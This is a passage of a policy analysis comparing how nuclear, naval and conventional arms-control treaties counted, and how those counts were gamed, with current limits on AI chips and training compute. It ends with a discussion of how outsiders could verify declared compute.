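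The freeze may have encouraged both sides to put more warheads on their existing launchers, since they couldn't add launchers. But adding warheads to a missile was cheaper than building more missiles, so both would probably have done it anyway. Most of the increase was therefore not gaming by the test in the first section.

### Heavy missiles and bigger silos

The rule on heavy missiles left more room for gaming. SALT I banned converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones, but the Soviet delegation would not agree on a definition of "heavy". The US delegation issued its own statement that it would treat as heavy any missile significantly larger in volume than the largest light missile then in service. That statement did not bind the Soviet Union, which later replaced many of its SS-11 missiles with the much larger SS-19. The SS-19 carried up to six warheads, and the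 Soviet Union classed it as light.

A larger missile may need a larger silo, and the limit on silos was loose too. The two sides agreed that the "dimensions" of a silo could grow by no more than 10 to 15%, without specifying whether that meant one dimension or all of them. Making a silo 15% deeper adds 15% to its volume. Making it 15% wider adds 32%, because the width counts twice:

1.15² ≈ 1.32

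Doing both adds 52%.

SALT II closed both gaps, but only after the SS-19 was in service. It limited growth in volume to 32%, however the owner achieved it. It also defined a heavy missile as one with a greater launch weight or payload than the SS-19, the heaviest light missile that either side had deployed. US officials in 2026 seem to have similarly set a chip limit just above a product already on sale.

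### SALT II: counting by type

The *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (SALT II) counted every missile of a given type as a multiple-warhead missile once a country had flight-tested that type with two or more independently targetable warheads. An SS-19 with one warhead therefore counted the same as an SS-19 with six. The treaty applied the same rule to launchers. All the silos in two Soviet missile fields, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, counted as multiple-warhead launchers because silos for different missiles there looked too much alike.

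The rule suited the evidence each side could collect. Each could track the other's test flights by radar and intercept the data the missiles sent back, but could not look inside the other's silos. The treaty banned encrypting those data when doing so would impede verification. It also banned rehearsing the release of more warheads than it allowed, even if nothing left the missile.

SALT II allowed each side up to 1,200 launchers for multiple-warhead missiles, of which 820 could be on land. A land-based missile could carry up to ten warheads, so those 820 launchers could still carry 8,200. The treaty therefore also limited how many warheads each existing type of missile could carry. The United States had tested the Minuteman III with seven, for example, but promised to deploy no more than three. Across 550 missiles, that meant 1,650 warheads instead of 3,850.

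The US Senate never approved SALT II, though both governments broadly kept to its limits for several years.

### Did the Backfire count?

Soviet negotiators described their Tu-22M bomber, which NATO called the Backfire, as a medium-range aircraft. American critics answered that it could reach the United States if it refuelled in the air or flew one way. SALT II listed existing heavy bombers by name and left the Backfire out.

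The Soviet Union had a strong reason to want the Backfire bomber left out of the count. In June 1979 it had 2,504 launchers and heavy bombers, so it would have had to give up 254 to reach the treaty's final limit of 2,250. Each Backfire that counted would have meant giving up one more launcher or bomber.

The two sides settled the matter outside the treaty. Two days before the signing, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev handed President Carter a statement promising not to give the Backfire the ability to strike the United States, including by in-flight refuelling. Brezhnev also confirmed that production would not exceed 30 a year. At that rate, the Soviet Union could have built about 195 more Backfires by the time the treaty was due to expire at the end of 1985, equal to nearly 9% of the treaty's final limit.

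Carter called the promises essential to the agreement, but they were hard to check. A satellite could count bombers at an airfield but couldn't measure their range, which depends on fuel, load, route and speed. START I also excluded the Backfire, under another declaration that was politically but not legally binding. The United States wanted exclusions too, and refused Soviet proposals to count American aircraft based in Europe or on carriers.

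Other aircraft stayed out of the count only if they looked different from the bombers that counted. The Soviet Union agreed to alter 31 bombers that it used as tankers, so that an observer could see that they couldn't perform a heavy bomber's mission. This made it harder to exempt a bomber by relabelling it as a tanker.

### START I: attributed warheads

START I, the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, was the first of the four treaties to limit warheads, but it didn't require anyone to count them. The treaty text in the US State Department's *START Treaty* assigns an agreed number of warheads to each type of missile. An inspector or satellite analyst counted the launchers and multiplied by that number. The US government's analysis describes a "warhead" in the treaty as a unit of account, not a physical object.

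This kind of attribution rule invites a designer to test a new missile with fewer warheads than it can carry. To prevent that, the negotiators set a minimum based on payload and on the lightest re-entry vehicle (the cone that protects a warhead on its way down) that the country had tested on the missile. For a missile with a payload of 1,100 kilograms and a 100-kilogram re-entry vehicle, the calculation is:

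0.40 × 1,100 / 100 = 4.4

The missile would count as carrying at least four warheads, even if its owner had tested it with only two. Modern missiles devote about half their payload to re-entry vehicles, but the Soviet Union insisted on a figure of 40% because some of its designs were less efficient.

Attribution could also make the count too high. The United States removed the last of its 50 Peacekeeper missiles in 2005 but did not destroy the silos. Each empty silo still counted as a missile with ten warheads, so the US total included 500 warheads that were no longer there.

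The negotiators knowingly agreed to undercount the weapons on bombers. The first 150 US bombers equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads each, though each could carry up to 20. The first 180 Soviet bombers of this kind counted as eight each, though each could carry up to 16. These rules could therefore leave out up to 1,500 American and 1,440 Soviet weapons. A bomber that carried only bombs and short-range missiles counted as one warhead, although it might hold 16 or more weapons.

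### New START: real warheads and nominal bombers

New START counted the re-entry vehicles on each missile instead of assigning each missile a fixed number of warheads. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) explains how this worked. Each country declared its total, and the other could make up to ten inspections a year at bases with deployed weapons. The hosts first gave inspectors a list of how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors then chose a missile to check against the list. If a country had overloaded a tenth of its missiles, ten random checks would have had about a 65% chance of finding at least one of them.

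Bombers counted as one warhead each. The New Paradigms Forum's *The “New START” Agreement*, a critical commentary, put the US force at 44 nuclear-capable B-52s and 16 B-2s. A B-52 can carry up to 20 weapons and a B-2 up to 16, so the same 60 aircraft could have very different totals:

| Way of counting | B-52s | B-2s | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons on board on an ordinary day | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New START | 44 | 16 | 60 |
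| START I, if all the B-52s are equipped for long-range cruise missiles | 440 | 16 | 456 |
| Full load | 880 | 256 | 1,136 |

The full load is a maximum, and the United States did not necessarily keep that many bomber weapons ready. The analyst Hans Kristensen, writing for the Federation of American Scientists in 2010, estimated that the United States had about 2,100 deployed strategic warheads, of which New START would count 1,650, and that Russia had about 2,600, of which it would count 1,740. By these estimates, the rule left out about 450 American and 860 Russian warheads.

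The low count for bombers also let countries put more warheads on missiles, because New START had no separate warhead limits for the two. With its bombers counted as 60 warheads, the United States could put 1,490 on missiles. Under START I's counting rules for bombers, it could have put only 1,094 on missiles. Kristensen concluded that the treaty lowered the legal limit without necessarily lowering the number of warheads.

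### Why accept a count that everyone knew was wrong?

Neither the United States nor Russia kept nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers day to day. The weapons were in storage bunkers. If negotiators had counted only the weapons actually loaded, as they did for missiles, every bomber would have counted as zero, according to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*.

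Kristensen reports that the United States wanted to count those stored weapons too, but Russia refused inspections of the bunkers. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Some Thoughts on the Bomber Counting Rule* (2010) suggests that Russia may also have wanted to keep counting no bomber weapons, as it had under the 2002 Moscow Treaty, which let each country decide for itself which warheads were "deployed".

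Secrecy explains why the negotiators needed an arbitrary number, but not why they set it at one. As Kristensen pointed out, they could have used 10, as in START I, or 12, a mid-range load, without inspecting any bunkers. A higher number would have forced the United States to take several hundred warheads off its missiles. Russia may not have wanted that either, since the Americans could have put them back later.

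The US government also gave a strategic reason for the low count. A bomber takes hours to reach its target and can turn back, while a missile arrives within about half an hour and cannot be recalled. Bombers are therefore poor weapons for a surprise attack, and a low count encourages countries to rely on them instead of missiles. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the United States had favoured bombers in this way for about 40 years.

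That argument holds only if bombers carry slow weapons. The Heritage Foundation's *An Independent Assessment of New START* objected that a country could arm its bombers with ballistic missiles, which START I had banned and New START did not. Such a bomber would have worked like a missile launcher but kept the discount. Neither country is known to have put a long-range ballistic missile on a heavy bomber, but the treaty did have a real weakness, because it didn't require the slow weapons that justified the discount.

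### Loopholes and concessions

An undercount was a concession, not a loophole, if both sides knew about it and accepted it when they signed. The bomber discounts were concessions because both governments could work out roughly how many weapons they were leaving out, and START I limited the number of aircraft that got the discount. A country that kept 20 weapons for a B-52 was using the treaty as both sides had agreed.

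Both governments knew about multiple warheads when they negotiated SALT I and chose not to limit them, so the omission was closer to a concession than a loophole. The treatment of the Backfire bomber was a concession with conditions, and critics mainly complained that the conditions were weak.

The SS-19 is the best example of a loophole. The United States had defined a heavy missile, but the Soviet Union did not accept the definition and then deployed the SS-19, which the definition was meant to rule out. Soviet negotiators probably knew that the missile was coming when they refused a definition. The deployment was lawful, and it kept the military value that the United States had wanted to limit.

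The United States did something similar under the Moscow Treaty. It wrote its own definition, which counted the weapons stored at bomber bases. According to Kristensen, it then moved large numbers of bombs and cruise missiles from those bases to central storage, which took them out of the count. The weapons still existed, though the move had some military effect because crews would have needed longer to load them.

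The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* lists additional silos, supposedly launch-control centres, among the alleged Soviet breaches of SALT I. If they were really missile silos, building them broke the freeze outright, and a better unit of account would not have prevented it. Under START I, the two sides agreed on detailed checks to ensure that neither converted control centres into launchers.

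### After New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026, after a five-year extension. Russia had suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would keep to the main limits. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026), a podcast recorded the week the treaty expired, discusses a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months.

By August there was still no replacement. The Russian daily Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that the United States had turned down Moscow's offer to keep the limits because it wanted a better agreement that included China. In late September a Kremlin spokesman said that talks should have started "yesterday", according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026). In November Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce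 nuclear risks, according to Blinova's *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (2026) in the Russian state outlet Sputnik, but this agreement set no limits.

The old counting rule still affects what each country can do. New START counted the warheads actually on missiles, so a country could meet the limit by taking some off and storing them. Kristensen noted in 2010 that the United States had many empty spaces on its missiles and a large reserve of warheads to fill them, while Russia had loaded its missiles nearly to capacity. Mamrov (2026), in *Гатилов*, a report on Russian state media, writes that a Russian envoy said in July 2026 that Washington had confirmed it was ready to reload warheads and re-equip some aircraft for nuclear weapons. The claim needs caution because the envoy was blaming the United States for the treaty's end, but the United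 States does have the spare capacity.

START I had dealt with this problem by limiting how many warheads a country could subtract from its total by removing them from missiles. If a country took more than two warheads off a missile, it usually also had to destroy the platform that held them and fit a smaller one.

### The parallel with compute

SALT I limited launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, so a country could add warheads without breaking the limit. A limit on a chip's peak speed has the same weakness. Nvidia's H20 stayed under such a limit, but its fast memory made it more capable than its peak speed suggested.

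TPP works like the fixed warhead numbers in START I. Every H100 has the same rating, whether it trains models around the clock or sits in a box, so an exporter doesn't have to know how the buyer will use it, just as an inspector didn't have to open a missile. The count is also wrong in similar ways, because it includes idle chips and gives too little weight to low-precision work.

Training compute is more like New START's count of real warheads. It measures what the developer did, but to learn the figure an outsider has to look inside the data centre or trust a declaration. The count also leaves out spare capacity. A company with 100,000 chips and a small training run has a low count today but could start a much larger run tomorrow, just as a country could add warheads to half-empty missiles.

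Like the bomber discount, the exemption for gaming cards depends on how the equipment is used, in this case for games. If buyers begin to fill data centres with the cards, the reason for the exemption disappears, just as the reason for discounting bombers would have disappeared if they had carried ballistic missiles.

The comparison with AI compute fails in several places. Warheads are discrete objects, and although they differ in power and accuracy, their destructive power doesn't grow after they are built. Better algorithms, however, can make the same amount of compute several times more effective. A treaty could therefore keep a limit of 1,550 warheads for 15 years with roughly the same meaning throughout, while the meaning of a fixed compute threshold would change.

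Missiles are also easier to monitor than AI training. A country has to flight-test a new missile, and other countries can see the flight, so SALT II could use tests to decide what counted. A training run involves no comparable public event. New START gave each missile its own identifier and limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, whereas AI chips number in the millions.

Nuclear warheads have no civilian use, so negotiators never had to exempt hospitals or online shops. A single chip, however, can train a language model, forecast the weather or recommend videos. A strict limit on chips therefore stops a lot of harmless work, and every exemption made to protect that work gives someone a reason to relabel restricted work as exempt.

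The most important difference is who owns the things being counted. Two governments owned all the missiles, and each accepted limits because the other did. That gave each a reason to tolerate inspections and hesitate to exploit a gap, since the other could respond in kind. Private companies own most AI chips. When a government limits what Nvidia can sell or what a developer can train without extra obligations, the company gets no matching concession, and its competitors may be in countries with no such rule.

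## How were limits on warships, tanks and nuclear tests gamed?

The missile treaties could rely on objects that satellites can photograph. Other treaties limited the weight of ships, the number of tanks in a region and the power of underground explosions, all of which are harder to measure from outside. Compute rules face similar problems because their counts also depend on what the definition excludes, where equipment is located and how well anyone can estimate a hidden quantity.

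### Warships: weight without fuel

The Washington treaty of 1922 limited the navies of Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy by "standard displacement". Displacement is the weight of water a floating ship pushes aside, which equals the ship's own weight. The standard figure included the crew, weapons, ammunition and stores, but not the fuel or the reserve water for the boilers, according to a newspaper printing of the treaty held by the National Library of New Zealand.

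The drafters left out fuel because some navies needed far more of it than others. An American cruiser had to be able to cross the Pacific, while an Italian one could stay in the Mediterranean. If fuel had counted, the Americans would have had to give up guns or armour to carry it. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval-history blog, calls the definition a useful compromise, though no ship was ever in the condition it describes. Long-range ships were still at some disadvantage, because the larger hull needed to hold the fuel did count.

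The treaty capped most warships other than battleships and aircraft carriers at 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but it did not limit how many cruisers a navy could have. Most British cruisers of the First World War had displaced 4,000 to 5,000 tons. Britain also had a few of about 9,750 tons that it wanted to keep, so the limit was set just above that. All five navies then routinely built cruisers close to 10,000 tons.

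To keep ships under the treaty's weight limit, designers used welding instead of rivets, light alloys for fittings, and armour so thin that sailors called some of the ships "tinclads". The US cruiser Pensacola came out about 900 tons under the limit, so its designers had given up protection that the treaty would have allowed. This weight-saving was lawful, and much of it was good engineering, but it was gaming when designers did it only to fit more guns under the limit.

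Navies also exploited the treaty's exclusions and definitions. The treaty let them add up to 3,000 tons to existing large ships for protection against aircraft and submarines. The United States applied this allowance to the carriers Lexington and Saratoga, which it was converting from unfinished battlecruisers. It declared them at 33,000 tons each, the maximum for such conversions, though they weighed about 36,000. The treaty also defined an aircraft carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons, so smaller ones did not count toward a country's carrier limit. Japan designed the Ryujo at about 8,000 tons to exploit this, but before it had finished the ship, the London treaty of 1930 closed the gap by counting carriers of every size.

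### The Mogami class

The London treaty applied the Washington definition of displacement to all surface warships, according to the text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*. It also set national totals for cruisers, with separate allowances for ships with guns above 6.1 inches and ships with guns of 6.1 inches or less. Japan had already used up its allowance for the heavier type, so it gave its next four cruisers, the Mogami class, fifteen 6.1-inch guns each. This made them light cruisers under the treaty, and Japan declared them at 8,500 tons.

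These are the declared and approximate actual standard displacements of several treaty-era ships. Naval reference works differ by a few hundred tons on the actual figures.

| Ship | Declared, tons | Actual, tons |
|---|---|---|
| Pensacola (US cruiser) | 9,100 | 9,100 |
| Myoko (Japanese cruiser) | 10,000 | 11,000 |
| Gorizia (Italian cruiser) | 10,000 | 11,700 |
| Mogami (Japanese cruiser) | 8,500 | 11,000 |
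| Lexington (US carrier) | 33,000 | 36,000 |

Naval Gazing describes the cheating as extensive and the Mogami class as probably the worst case. By the figures above, the four ships together weighed about 10,000 tons more than Japan had declared, the weight of another cruiser.

Not all of that excess was deliberate. The ships were designed to weigh about 9,500 tons, so the declaration was false from the start, and that part was a violation. But they also carried too many weapons for such light hulls, and after storm damage in 1935 Japan had to strengthen them, which added weight the designers hadn't planned.

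Japan designed the ships so that it could later replace their guns with 8-inch ones, and it did this in 1939 and 1940, after the treaties had expired. This was gaming, because the ships were heavy cruisers built to qualify temporarily as light ones. The 2022 US chip rule dealt with a similar problem by counting any link speed that a buyer could program a chip to reach.

Navies had no right to weigh each other's ships. Britain found out about the Gorizia's excess weight only because the damaged cruiser came into Gibraltar for repairs in 1936.

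The fuel exclusion resembles the EU's exclusion of publicly accessible synthetic data from training compute. Both have a sensible purpose but encourage people to move as much as they can into the excluded category. Fuel was fairly safe to leave out, because extra fuel let a ship sail further but didn't give it more guns. Synthetic data directly improves the model, so leaving it out weakens the count more.

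### Tanks: moving equipment out of the region

On 19 November 1990, 22 states signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. It limited tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains, but did not count equipment east of the Urals. Each state had to destroy or convert most of what it held above its limit.

The Soviet Union moved a great deal of equipment there before signing. The table takes holdings from figures published by the Federation of American Scientists, transfers from the Soviet government's *Statement of the Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991), and limits from a US Senate committee report, the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections and Verification*.

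| | Held in the region, July 1988 | Declared there, November 1990 | Moved east, January 1989 to signature | Soviet limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 41,580 | 20,694 | 16,400 | 13,150 |
| Armoured vehicles | 57,800 | 29,348 | 15,900 | 20,000 |
| Artillery pieces | 42,400 | 13,828 | 25,000 | 13,175 |

By its own declaration, the Soviet Union had to give up about 7,500 tanks and 650 artillery pieces. If it had left the transferred equipment in place, it would have had to give up about 23,900 tanks and 25,700 artillery pieces. The Heritage Foundation complained in *Moscow's Actions Jeopardize Conventional Arms Control* that NATO had expected the treaty to destroy about 80,000 pieces of Soviet equipment, and that Moscow would now destroy less than half of that.

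The Soviet Union had other reasons for the move. In December 1988 its leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had announced large withdrawals from Eastern Europe, and the withdrawn equipment needed a new location. About 8,000 of the tanks went to units in the east, but another 8,400 went into storage, along with most of the artillery. According to the Senate report, the Soviets apparently made the transfers partly to avoid destroying equipment. The British government told Parliament in March 1991 that the stockpile was worrying but "not illegal under the treaty" (Hansard 1991). The transfers were gaming to the extent that Moscow made them to avoid the limits.

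Western governments also made a measurement error. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *From Treaty Signature to Ratification*, US officials first told President Bush that between 20,000 and 40,000 items were missing from the Soviet data. The Soviet foreign minister had sent Washington figures for the transfers five weeks before the signing, and those figures largely explained the gap. By January 1991 US intelligence had cut its estimate of the discrepancy to 2,000 or 3,000 items.

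### Tanks: moving equipment to the navy

The Soviet high command had also reassigned three army divisions to naval infantry and coastal defence forces. Soviet diplomats argued that the treaty did not cover naval units and therefore did not limit the 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces that these forces now held in the region. They also left out 1,701 armoured vehicles belonging to the Strategic Rocket Forces, which ran the country's land-based nuclear missiles, saying these vehicles were for internal security.

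The Soviet argument about the navy had some plausibility, because the negotiators had agreed to leave naval forces as such out of the talks. But the treaty counted equipment on land in the region, with listed exceptions, and naval ownership wasn't one of them. The other 21 signatories rejected the Soviet attempt to get around the limits by reassigning tanks to the navy. The US legal analysis in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements* says the Soviet reading had no basis in either the text or the negotiating record. The treaty was not yet in force, but on the other signatories' reading, keeping those tanks above the limits after it took effect would have been a violation.

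The negotiators had guarded against the same trick with aircraft, but not with tanks. A side declaration limited land-based naval aircraft to 430 for each alliance, and 400 for any one country, to stop the Soviet Union from transferring air force planes to its navy.

Changes on paper could also reduce inspections. The treaty based the number of routine inspections on how many units and sites held equipment it limited. After the transfers east, the Soviet total of such units and sites fell from about 1,500 to under 1,000. Inspectors could visit 20% of them in the first 120 days, so the limit for that period fell from about 300 inspections to fewer than 200. Naval and coastal units were outside this system.

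The United States refused to ratify the treaty until Moscow backed down. Secretary of State James Baker said that of 22 signatories, "only one has changed the rules". On 14 June 1991, the two sides reached a settlement in Vienna that did not require either to admit that its reading of the treaty was wrong. In its legally binding *Statement by the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991), Moscow kept the equipment in its naval units but promised to cut its other forces by the same amount. It also agreed that equipment on land in the region would count "irrespective of assignment", apart from stated exceptions.

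The settlement also included concessions. The Strategic Rocket Forces kept their 1,701 uncounted vehicles, partly because Washington wanted Soviet nuclear weapons to be well guarded. Other states could inspect the naval units only by requesting a challenge inspection, which the Soviet Union could refuse. Moscow could also meet part of its obligation by taking out the seats on one side of 753 armoured carriers and welding in ammunition racks, which would turn them into a type that did not count.

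The Soviet Union made a separate political promise to destroy or convert at least 6,000 tanks, 1,500 armoured vehicles and 7,000 artillery pieces east of the Urals by the end of 1995. That was about a quarter of the equipment it had moved there. The Federation of American Scientists' *Destruction Commitments East of the Urals* reports that Russia, which inherited the promise, missed the deadline because of the expense, and that the other states accepted a new one in 2000. A Russian general said years of bad weather had made the equipment useless, so it was no longer a threat.

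Compute can also move across a boundary, and more easily than tanks. A Chinese company that trains a model on rented chips in Malaysia never has to bring the chips to China, so a limit on chips in China restricts it less than the CFE limits restricted an army that needed its tanks in Europe. The November 2026 rule on linked data centres raises a similar question about whether equipment in separate places still works as one system. Moving chips to an exempt use, such as recommending videos, is similar to reassigning the divisions. The 1991 settlement dealt with the reassignments by counting equipment whatever unit it belonged to. Regulators could likewise count chips whatever they are used for, but they would have to give up the exemptions for civilian work.

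### Nuclear tests: estimating an explosion from a distance

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1974, limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, write that the United States first considered 75 kilotons, then proposed 100, and raised its offer to 150 at the summit because the defense secretary insisted. They think the US government chose 150 mainly because it would hardly affect the American weapons programme.

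The limit took effect only in 1976, and both countries could test larger weapons until then. The American tests had yields about two to seven times the limit. The director of Lawrence Livermore, a US weapons laboratory, later testified that these tests had provided enough data to certify the warheads for two new missiles and a new bomb. He assumed the Soviet Union had done the same. This was the clearest gaming of the limit, though both governments had agreed to the delay and knew what it allowed. Chip buyers have a similar opportunity whenever a government announces a restriction before it takes effect.

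The negotiators did close one loophole with a second treaty, which applied the 150-kiloton limit to individual "peaceful" explosions, such as those for digging canals, so that neither country could pass off a larger weapons test as engineering.

To check the limit, each side measured seismic waves from the other's tests. American analysts relied mainly on P waves, which travel through the body of the Earth much as sound travels through air. Seismologists first convert the height of the recorded wave into a magnitude, m, and then convert the magnitude into an explosive yield. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give this formula for large explosions at the US test site in Nevada:

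log₁₀(yield in kilotons) = 1.25m − 4.95

The rock under Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of a P wave's energy, while the rock under the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, is old and cold and transmits the waves well. An explosion of the same size therefore looked larger in Kazakhstan. American scientists had seen this effect in 1965, when an 80-kiloton test in Alaska was estimated at 300 kilotons using the Nevada formula.

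Analysts can correct for the difference by subtracting a fixed amount from the magnitude of each Soviet test. Because the scale is logarithmic, a small change in the correction makes a large difference to the yield. Here is the calculation for a test of magnitude 6.2, about the size of the largest Soviet ones after 1976:

| Correction | Adjusted magnitude | Estimated yield, kilotons |
|---|---|---|
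| None | 6.2 | 631 |
| 0.2, adopted by the US government in 1977 | 6.0 | 355 |
| 0.35 | 5.85 | 230 |
| 0.45, the best estimate for Kazakhstan | 5.75 | 173 |

The US government's scientific panel accepted in 1977 that a correction was needed, but chose one about half as large as the seismic data suggested because it wanted to be sure of catching any Soviet violation. This predictably made lawful tests near the limit look illegal. From 1981 the government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

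### Were the accusations wrong?

The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* defended the estimates that some tests exceeded the limit by arguing that tests in the same area share the same geological bias, so analysts can compare them accurately. Most of the tests that seemed too large were in one part of the Kazakhstan site. Comparing them can show which were larger without establishing the actual size of any of them. If the correction for the site was too small, all the largest tests there would appear to break the limit, so the pattern fits a measurement error just as well as cheating.

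The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests appeared to exceed the 150-kiloton limit under some methods of estimating yield. About as many American tests appeared to exceed it under the same methods. The study concluded that the Soviet pattern was consistent with compliance.

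Some Soviet tests may still have exceeded the limit. Even with the full correction, Evernden and Marsh calculated an average of about 175 kilotons for the five largest. They thought the tests might have been slightly too large, or the correction slightly too small. The treaty tolerated one or two small, unintended breaches a year because nobody could predict a yield exactly.

Some of the uncertainty was random, and analysts could reduce it by combining different kinds of seismic wave. If each method is accurate to within a factor of 2 and their errors are independent, three methods together are accurate to within a factor of about 1.5:

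2^(1/√3) ≈ 1.5

But averaging doesn't remove a bias that affects every measurement in the same direction. To correct that bias, scientists needed Soviet explosions whose size they knew by some other means. The treaty provided for an exchange of such data, but only after ratification. The US Senate held up ratification partly because senators doubted that anyone could measure the tests well enough, which delayed the data that would have eased their doubts.

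### Calibration on site

In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure a nuclear test at its site. The American method, called CORRTEX, used an electrical cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushed the cable, and how fast the cable shortened indicated the yield to within about 30%.

In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, Sykes and Ekstrom used seismic waves to calculate a yield of 113 kilotons for the Soviet test that September, very close to the on-site results. This is stronger evidence than another reanalysis of old records because it checks the seismic method against a separate measurement. Van der Vink and Paine report that seismic estimates for four earlier Soviet tests were within 30% of the yields Soviet scientists published in 1989.

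The on-site method, CORRTEX, also had errors. It measured the American test in Nevada at 155 to 163 kilotons, which would have put the United States over the limit. Soviet seismologists estimated 140 kilotons, which was the planned yield. The Soviet news agency reported that the method the Americans preferred had shown an American "violation".

In 1990 the Bush administration stopped describing the Soviet violations as "likely", and the Senate unanimously approved the treaty. Van der Vink and Paine believe the dispute lasted so long because officials who opposed a complete test ban exaggerated the uncertainty. Both had criticized the government's case, and van der Vink had directed the congressional study, so their judgement and the study's are not independent. But Evernden and Marsh reached a similar conclusion about the correction before the study came out.

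Epoch AI's estimates of training compute from benchmark scores are about as accurate as the old seismic estimates of nuclear test yields. They rely on a relationship derived from models with known compute. That relationship may not hold for developers who work differently, just as the Nevada formula did not hold in Kazakhstan. A regulator who always assumes the highest plausible figure would repeat the 1977 mistake.

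The EU's 30% margin for developers' own estimates is about as wide as the error in CORRTEX, but it is easier to exploit because a developer can see two estimates before choosing which to use. A country that tested a 200-kiloton bomb could not know in advance whether random errors would make it look like 150 kilotons or 250.

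## Can an outsider check the count?

Seismologists could record a Soviet nuclear test from another continent. Nobody can do that with a training run, and the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on figures that developers report themselves, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. How hard it is for someone else to confirm a figure depends on what it measures:

| Number | Who produces it | What an outsider needs to confirm it |
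|---|---|---|
| One chip's TPP | The manufacturer | The specifications and a sample chip |
| Aggregate TPP | The data-centre operator | A chip count, plus records of customers, owners and network links |
| Training compute | The developer | Evidence of what the chips did throughout the run |

### Chips and data centres

A chip's peak speed follows from its design. By Nvidia's figures, an H100 has 528 matrix units that each do 1,024 operations per clock cycle at 16 bits, and it runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second:

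528 × 1,024 × (1.83 × 10^9) ≈ 989 × 10^12 operations per second

A laboratory can test a chip's rated speed by timing large multiplications. But a timing test only proves that the chip is at least as fast as measured. An exporter who wanted a low rating could switch off a faster mode before the test, so the laboratory also has to find out whether the buyer could switch it back on.

Aggregate TPP is harder to confirm. An inspector in a data centre can count 758 H100s but can't see who is using them, who owns the customer or whether the site shares work with another site. Checking those things takes contracts, company registers and network diagrams. Cloud providers can check their customers' identities and owners, much as banks do. Egan and Heim have proposed that each provider add up a customer's chip-hours and raise a warning when the total reaches set fractions of a threshold, without looking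 at the customer's code or data. Providers would still miss a customer who split the work among them, unless they shared their totals.

### Checks on a training run

| Check | What it can confirm | Main weakness | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing and usage records | The most a customer could have computed | Omits other providers and the developer's own chips | Providers already collect them |
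| Power draw | That many chips were busy | Other heavy computing looks similar | Metering is routine; its error rate for detecting training is unknown |
| Chip registry | Who owns the chips | Smuggled and resold chips | Proposed; researchers have built partial lists |
| Location check | Roughly where a chip is | The chip has to answer | Nvidia has built optional software |
| Logs and saved model states | That the declared training took place | Undeclared training | Proposed |
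| Random inspection | That few chips did undeclared work | Unknown sites | Routine for missiles, proposed for chips |

The run in the first section used 1,000 H100s for 100 days, which comes to 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation. The cloud provider's bill would show 2.4 million chip-hours. If the run used 16-bit arithmetic, the chips could have done at most 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP in that time, even at full speed, so the bill would be enough to show that the run stayed below the EU line. At 8 bits the maximum is 1.7 × 10^25, which is above the line, so the bill would not be enough.

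Software can help establish whether rented chips were training a model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. That accuracy would still produce many false alarms. If one job in 100 is a training run and the software misclassifies 5% of jobs, it will flag about five other jobs for every training run. Nobody has systematically tested such software on users who disguise their work.

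Power meters give a rougher check. The example cluster would draw about a megawatt and so use about 2.4 million kilowatt-hours over the 100 days. That fits a 16-bit run of 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, but it also fits an 8-bit run with twice as many FLOP, or 100 days of weather forecasting.

Registries and location checks can show where chips are, but not what they are doing. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but has matched only 15% to specific buildings, in a search limited to large sites. A location check measures how quickly a chip answers a server at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away and can't be in Shanghai. Delays can make a chip seem further away than it is, but it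 can't seem closer unless someone has copied the secret key that identifies it. Nvidia confirmed in December 2025 that it had built location software, but installing it is optional, so smugglers presumably won't use it.

The most direct check on a declared run is to repeat part of it. Developers save the model's parameters at intervals during training. An inspector could load one saved state, repeat the next stretch of training on the same data, and compare the result with the next saved state. Rounding differs slightly between chips, so the inspector would have to tolerate small discrepancies. Repeating 1% of the example run would cost about $48,000 at $2 per chip-hour.

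This would prove that the developer did the work it declared, but a developer who wants a low count will leave work out. Inspectors would have to compare the confirmed work with the billing records and ask what the chips were doing the rest of the time. The developer could truthfully answer that they were running experiments, most of which the EU doesn't count.

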